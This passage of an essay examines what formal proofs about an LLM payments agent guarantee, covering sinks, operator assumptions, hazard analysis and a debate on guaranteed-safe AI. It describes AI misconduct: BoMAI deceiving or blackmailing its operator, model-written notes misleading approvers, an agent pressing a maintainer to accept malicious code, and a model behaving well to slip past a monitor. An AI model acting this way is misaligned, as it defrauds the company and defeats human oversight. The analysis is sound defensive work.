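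Cohen and colleagues do not rely on the operator's judgement for safety either. They write that a human in the loop "is not a safety measure" and is there for tasks that no program can score. They expect that BoMAI may deceive the operator, because convincing answers earn rewards whether or not they are correct, but they consider this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error. They also discuss the possibility that BoMAI blackmails the operator by demanding high rewards and threatening to cause damage outside the room. They reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This again assumes something about how a person responds to a text, in this case that the operator stays calm and keeps to the plan.

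### Over-approximating a person

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about the world as well as about programs, so they need sound formal models of whatever the AI can affect. Ammann argues that these models need not be exact. For example, a proof can use a correct statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, even if the statement doesn't predict the temperature. A critic asked her how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The question matters because Ammann wants to use the approach for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology.

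Basin and colleagues' untrained human is a sound over-approximation, since it may do anything. But it includes the operator who approves every proposal, so it cannot support R. The operator who compares every card with the list does support R, but a real operator may not always do so. The objection is therefore that nobody knows how to describe a set of behaviours wide enough to include real people influenced by any text, yet narrow enough to prove something useful. A counterpart to the temperature limit might be that the operator approves at most 1% of false proposals, whatever they have read. Physics can justify a limit on temperature, but tests on operators support the 1% limit only for texts like those tested.

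Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the approach is best suited to domains with a solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She has doubts about chatbots because natural language is open-ended. She also thinks the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out reliably.

Such averaging makes demand on an electrical grid predictable, but text could undermine it. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 10% chance of using the oven at 6:00, independently of one another. The expected number of ovens in use is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30, and the chance of more than 1,150 is below one in a million. A planner can safely use 1,150 as an upper limit. But if all the households receive the same persuasive message at 5:55, their decisions are no longer independent, and the number of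 ovens in use may exceed the limit. Similarly, an operator's 96 decisions in a day are not independent if the operator read the same note before making them all.

The critic also asked how much economically valuable work has answers that someone can prove correct and unique. In the payments example, matching an invoice with an order and a delivery note may have such an answer, but deciding whether to believe a note about a supplier's phone call does not.

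## Where should the boundary be drawn, and what can then be claimed?

A proof cannot establish whether a supplier really phoned, so the company has to decide how much of its payments process the proof will cover and what to tell people about the rest. Moving the boundary outwards brings the proved property closer to the company's goal of paying only what it owes, but it also adds assumptions that are harder to check.

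### Three places for the boundary

The narrowest boundary encloses the program's actions, so payments are the only boundary events. A wider one includes every sink. The widest covers the whole organisation, including everyone who reads the text and every way money can leave the company. Each column of the table keeps the guarantees and assumptions of the columns to its left.

| | Program's actions | Every sink | Whole organisation |
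|---|---|---|---|
| What an author can prove for any model | Each payment matches an approval and stays within the limits | Cards are faithful, the log is intact, labels are correct and messages have a maximum size | The company pays only what it owes, if the assumptions below hold |
| What the proof must assume | The trusted base works, and the agent has no other route to the bank | The list of sinks is complete, and nobody copies text out of them | Staff respond correctly to everything they read |
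| Who can check the assumption | Engineers, by inspecting code and credentials | Engineers, together with whoever manages files, backups and contracts | Managers and auditors, by testing staff on a sample of cases |

An engineer can look for a second set of bank credentials by searching a limited number of machines. It is harder to check that the list of sinks is complete, because a single forgotten folder of screenshots makes it incomplete. Inspection cannot show how staff will respond to a text they have not seen.

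Only the widest boundary yields R, the requirement that the company pays only its debts. R follows from the proved property P and the reader assumption K in a few lines. But checking those lines in Dafny would add hardly any confidence in R, because the doubt is about K.

Designers of warning systems faced the same choice long before language models. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, describes their dilemma. They can keep people out, which makes the system's behaviour easier to predict, or let people intervene and correct the machine's mistakes. Designers usually try to avoid this dilemma by specifying what the system does relative to what its operators do. Smith objects that they then describe only internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a wire, when the aim was to "launch a missile only if the attack is real".

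P is a compromise of this kind, since it mentions approvals and not debts. It still excludes a payment of 50,000 euros and a payment that nobody approved, both of which a company would be glad to exclude. Smith therefore goes too far when he concludes that such a proof shows only that the system will behave as it behaves, but he is right that the company wanted more than P guarantees.

The proof should end at the sinks, because a sink is the last point at which a program can enforce a rule. The theorem about payments should be separate from the theorems about text. If someone later finds a forgotten sink, the limit on hidden messages may no longer hold, but P will, because it does not depend on the list of sinks. R belongs in a separate statement, together with the evidence for K.

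### Where verified systems have failed

Research on older verified software gives some idea of how assumptions at a boundary fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. The parts that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long.

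Several of these bugs resemble problems in the payments agent. One server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not escape them in a client's text, so a client could hide a second command in an argument. A note that imitates an approval entry in a plain-text log exploits the same mistake.

In another system, the specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. P had a similar gap at first, since it allowed two payments on one approval. The build tool for the system Fonseca and colleagues tested was also faulty. If the prover crashed, the tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false.

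The study also supports verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, whereas a year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 among 555 bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, but they give a convincing reason for the absence of protocol bugs in the verified ones. A mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake. Code outside the proof and assumptions about readers have no such second check.

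The study covers a small sample of three research prototypes, and none of the 16 bugs involved a person misled by a text, so it supports a conclusion about readers only by analogy. Readers are also harder to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that imitates a faulty network or disk and runs checks on the verifier, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A company cannot generate an operator's possible responses in the same way.

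Smith's main example does involve readers. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because it compares a program with a specification, and both would have relied on the same picture of the world, which left out the moon. He says such a proof shows "relative consistency" rather than correctness. When he wrote, verification could handle a few hundred lines, and the three systems in the later study have between 20,000 and 54,000, but a longer proof still compares a program with a specification.

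At Thule, the readers prevented the disaster. The officials who assessed the report doubted it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The machine had none of this information. A careful operator might likewise know that a supplier went bankrupt last week before any file shows it. A company that removes people from its process to make a proof easier also removes this kind of correction.

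Smith also describes a false alarm caused by a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack. An operator mounted the tape on a spare computer, which then automatically took over from the main one. For some tense moments, staff took the simulation for a real attack. The tape was harmless where its makers expected people to use it. A list of sinks therefore has to include the places that data can reach after a failure or a change of equipment.

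### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

The designers at Thule did not know they had made an assumption about the moon, so they could not have tested it. Hazard analysis is a way to search for such omissions. Analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work backwards to the behaviour that could cause them. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method common in aviation, they look especially at interactions between parts that each work as intended.

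*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and asks what each of them values. The opposite of each value is a potential loss. The analyst then looks for system behaviour that could lead to each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes requirements. Engineers turn these into rules that a program can check.

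Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent correctly moves the meeting and emails Bob about the change, but the subject line gives the appointment as the reason. Every tool call is of a permitted kind, and no attacker is involved. The harm is entirely in what Bob learns from the text, so a proof that the agent emails only the people invited to a meeting would not prevent it.

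Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements and turn each into a rule. Emails must not contain private information unless the user agrees, so no email may contain data labelled as private from its recipient. Everyone invited must hear promptly of any change, so an email to each person must directly follow every change. They checked formal models with and without these rules using Alloy, a tool that searches all possible runs up to a fixed length. Alloy found the leak in the model without the rules and no violation in the model with them. They have not yet built the system or measured how many hazards the method finds. Their rules also let the user approve exceptions, which reintroduces approval fatigue.

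The same questions reveal a gap in the payments example, which has so far concentrated on the company's losses from paying false debts. Late payment also harms suppliers. An operator who reads "this firm has sent us forged invoices before" may reject a genuine invoice. P and K would still be true, because they restrict only approvals, and R would still be true, because the company would have paid nothing it does not owe. But the text would have harmed the supplier, and perhaps the company too if deliveries stopped.

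No proof about the scaffold can guarantee that every genuine invoice will reach the operator, because an arbitrary model may return `Stop`. The remedy is a separate program, without a language model, that sends a list of every invoice unpaid for 20 days to someone other than the operator.

A false log entry can also harm the operator. If the company investigates a wrong payment and finds the note "operator warned, approved anyway" in the log, it may blame the operator for ignoring a warning that never appeared. Labels that show who wrote each entry help, provided the investigators look at them.

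Hazard analysis gives people a method for identifying possible losses, but it cannot show that their list is complete. Another team might think of a loss that the first one missed, and Thule's designers might have asked all these questions without thinking of the moon. Moon and Varshney leave the same task to people when they warn that a policy may fail to capture what its authors intended.

### From sinks to assumptions

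A company can turn all this into a procedure with five steps:

1. State the losses to avoid, using hazard analysis.
2. Follow every piece of data the model returns, from the moment the scaffold receives it until the last copy disappears, and list each sink and its readers.
3. Mark each sink as closed (nothing the model chose reaches a reader there), bounded (the model has a limited number of choices), labelled (the text keeps a record of its origin) or left to an assumption.
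4. Write each assumption as a sentence that could be false, with the evidence for it and an observation that would refute it.
5. Publish the proved property, the assumptions and the evidence together.

Suppose the company using the payments agent has adopted the main repairs described earlier. The model proposes a payment by giving the number of an open order and an amount. Trusted code finds the supplier, the account and the documents in the company's records and displays them without the model's notes. The company has 40 approved suppliers and 200 open orders. Each payment is limited to 10,000 euros, and the monthly total to 300,000 euros. The scaffold sorts each day's proposals by order number and shows them at a fixed time.

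| Sink | Readers | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval card | Operator | Bounded | 200 orders and a million possible amounts give at most 28 bits per card |
| Payment order | Bank and supplier | Bounded | Trusted code writes the name, account and reference, so the order carries no more than the card |
| Record of payments | Accounts agent | Bounded | The accounts agent receives the payments but none of the notes |
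| Record of opened files | Administrators | Bounded | The model picks from a numbered list of 1,000 files, which gives about 10 bits per file |
| Replies that the parser rejects | Engineers | Bounded | The scaffold deletes the reply and records only that an error occurred |
| Notes in the log | The next day's model | Labelled, with an assumption | The label shows that a model wrote the note, but the note can still affect later proposals |
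| Notes in the log | Engineers who investigate faults | Assumption | They need the full text |
| Backups of the log | Whoever restores them | Labelled | The backup includes the labels |
| Copies on the model provider's servers | The provider's staff and software | Assumption | The company cannot inspect them |
| Training data | Future models | Closed | The company keeps the log out of its training data |

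Some of these sinks are easy to miss. In the original design, the model could write any file path. A path such as "/urgent/ask finance to release invoice 41" leads to no file, but the file server may record the failed request, and an administrator may read it. The scaffold's own error file poses the same problem, because it stores rejected requests, which contain text chosen by the model, for engineers to read. Replies that the parser cannot read are worse, because they can contain anything.

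The marks also need checking. An engineer can prove that the scaffold deletes rejected replies, but only the company's discipline keeps the log out of its training data. A small bound can still be unsafe, because a single bit can determine whether a payment is made.

Five assumptions remain about the people and models that read the output. The next table uses invented figures to show what usable evidence would look like.

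| Assumption | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators approve fewer than 1% of cards for payments the company does not owe | They rejected all 300 false cards in a test | Seven or more approvals in the next 300 false cards |
| No operator sees or hears the agent's notes before deciding | Operators cannot open the log, and colleagues have instructions not to repeat it | An email or chat in which an operator receives a note |
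| After reading old notes, the model makes at most one false proposal in 500 | An audit of 5,000 proposals found four false ones | 18 or more false proposals in the next 5,000 |
| Engineers who read the notes never change the supplier register or the scaffold on the strength of a note alone | Each change must cite a document from outside the agent | A change whose only support is a note |
| The provider shows the text to nobody who can affect the company's payments | The provider has promised this in its contract | A leak, or an admission by the provider |

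The thresholds allow for chance. If operators approved exactly 1% of false cards, they would approve seven or more in 300 about 3% of the time. If one proposal in 500 were false, 18 or more false proposals in 5,000 would occur about 1.4% of the time. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, a manager can explain away each bad result as an exception.

The evidence differs greatly in strength. The company can repeat the test with false cards whenever it likes. It can only partly check the second assumption, because nobody records conversations in the corridor. For the provider, it has only a promise that nobody but the provider could check, so an outside auditor would probably begin there.

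As with the earlier tests, the 1% estimate applies only to false cards like those the staff wrote. This table supports an estimate of how often R will fail, but R in its original form does not follow from it, because K allowed no wrong approvals.

As in the earlier example, at 5,000 proposals a year these rates give an average of at most one wrong payment every ten years, or a loss of up to 1,000 euros a year. The proved limit of 300,000 euros a month allows up to 3.6 million euros a year. The larger figure holds for any model and any operator, while the smaller one holds only if both keep behaving as they did in the tests. A company that publishes only one figure omits either the proved limit or the average loss estimated from the tests.

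### The claim in full

A press release might say:

> Our payments agent is mathematically proven to make only authorised payments, whatever the AI does.

This claim is true if "authorised" means that somebody clicked "approve". Most people will take it to mean that the company owed the money, which nobody has proved. The phrase "whatever the AI does" makes the claim more misleading, because the AI can influence the person who clicks.

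With the invented figures from the tables, an honest version could read as follows:

> We have proved the following for every reply the language model could give. Our program sends a payment only to one of 40 listed suppliers, and only after someone has approved that supplier and amount in the same run. Each approval leads to at most one payment. No payment exceeds 10,000 euros, and the total never exceeds 300,000 euros a month. Dafny has checked the proof. The proof assumes that the compiler, the reply parser, the approval screen and the supplier register work correctly, and that the agent has no other access to our bank. It does not cover transfers that our staff make by hand. We have not proved that we owe the money we pay, and we rely on our operators to judge that. In a test, they rejected all 300 false payments that our staff had prepared, so we estimate that they approve fewer than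 1% of false payments of this kind. A model that searched for the most confusing payments might get more of them approved. We repeat the test every quarter and will withdraw the estimate if operators approve seven or more false payments in 300. We do not show operators the agent's notes, but we cannot rule out that they hear about them from colleagues. Engineers read the notes when they investigate faults. Our model provider also holds copies, and for those we rely on its contract. We do not guarantee that the agent will propose every invoice we owe, but a separate program lists any left unpaid.

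The full version is about fifteen times as long as the slogan, and few customers will read it. But a buyer or an auditor can find its weak points, and someone could notice if any of its sentences were false.

The slogan may even do damage inside the company, because operators who hear that the agent makes only authorised payments have less reason to open the contract. In the labelling experiment described earlier, people who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes. Exaggerating what the proof shows could therefore make the assumption behind the company's estimate less likely to hold.

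### Is such a guarantee worth having?

People who have studied formal verification closely disagree about the value of a guarantee that leaves so much uncovered. They mostly disagree about guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier checks outputs against a safety specification and a formal model of the world. To cover influence through readers, that model has to include people.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach doesn't solve the problem. Its advocates have "just moved it around a bit", since they now have to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He likes formal verification and wants it among the available methods, but he objects to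 exaggerated claims about it.

Andrew Dickson illustrates the problem with the example of someone who wants a proof that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone. The recipient might post the answer on social media, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so whoever writes the proof cannot tell whose minds to model. Misinforming is also hard to define, because a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. The notes in the payments log raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The company knows who its operators are, but it has no definition of a misleading note that a program could check.

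Nora Ammann replies that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world. Her approach at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them. It can also include a monitor that compares the world model with what happens and switches the system to a more cautious mode if they diverge.

A payments company could build such a monitor by mixing 25 false cards into each month's work. If the operators' error rate rose from 1% to 10%, they would have a 93% chance of approving at least one false card, and the scaffold could then lower the payment limit until someone had investigated. At the original rate of 1%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about one month in five, which may be tolerable. But the monitor detects only a general decline in attention, so it would give no warning if a model behaved well for a year and then proposed one exceptionally confusing payment.

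A company should keep monitoring because its assumptions about readers need continued checking. One critic finds it revealing that advocates plan for monitors, since a real guarantee would make them pointless. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but not to monitoring. Even a researcher who works on the approach has called its name a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

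Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote two of the papers that Dickson criticizes, emphasizes gatekeepers, which are simple programs that stand between an AI system and the world and let an output through only if it comes with a valid proof. In one of his examples, the gatekeeper controls a machine that makes DNA. Critics took this to require a proof that a given sequence is harmless to people, which is far beyond current biology. Omohundro answers that a safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would only have to enforce it.

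This also moves the problem, but to somewhere easier to check. The supplier register does the same for payments. Somebody still has to decide which firms belong in it, and that person may read misleading text. But the register has only 40 entries, they change rarely, and two people can spend a day on each one. The original question was how a hurried operator would respond to any of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible notes. Moving the problem is useful only if the new assumption is easier to check than the old one. It clearly is for lists of suppliers or DNA sequences. Nobody has found a comparable list for free text that a person has to read and act on, so Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson's objection still applies there.

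Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a safety proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. If he is right, leaving readers outside the boundary becomes more serious as software improves, because a model that can no longer get past the program can still try to influence the operator. In AISI's exercise, an agent had already tried to influence a person when it pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code.

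Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also has limits. Threat modelling, like hazard analysis, can find a risk that the proof does not cover, such as the rejection of a genuine invoice. But it lists only the attacks that someone thought of, while P covers every sequence of actions. The two methods also help each other. Once P has excluded large and unapproved payments, threat modellers can concentrate on operators, notes and the register.

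Moon and Varshney make the most modest and most easily defended claim in this dispute. They write that a verified layer is "not a complete safety solution" and recommend combining it with sandboxes, statistical tests and methods that work on the model itself. They leave persuasion to those other methods, so their claim is consistent with the criticism that a proof about actions does not protect readers.

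The argument for the proof's lasting value also shows why the proof cannot simply extend to readers. The guarantee requires that the running program match its formal description, and a more capable model does not make that any less true. An assumption about readers may stop holding as models improve, because a better model may write more convincing notes or find more confusing payments.
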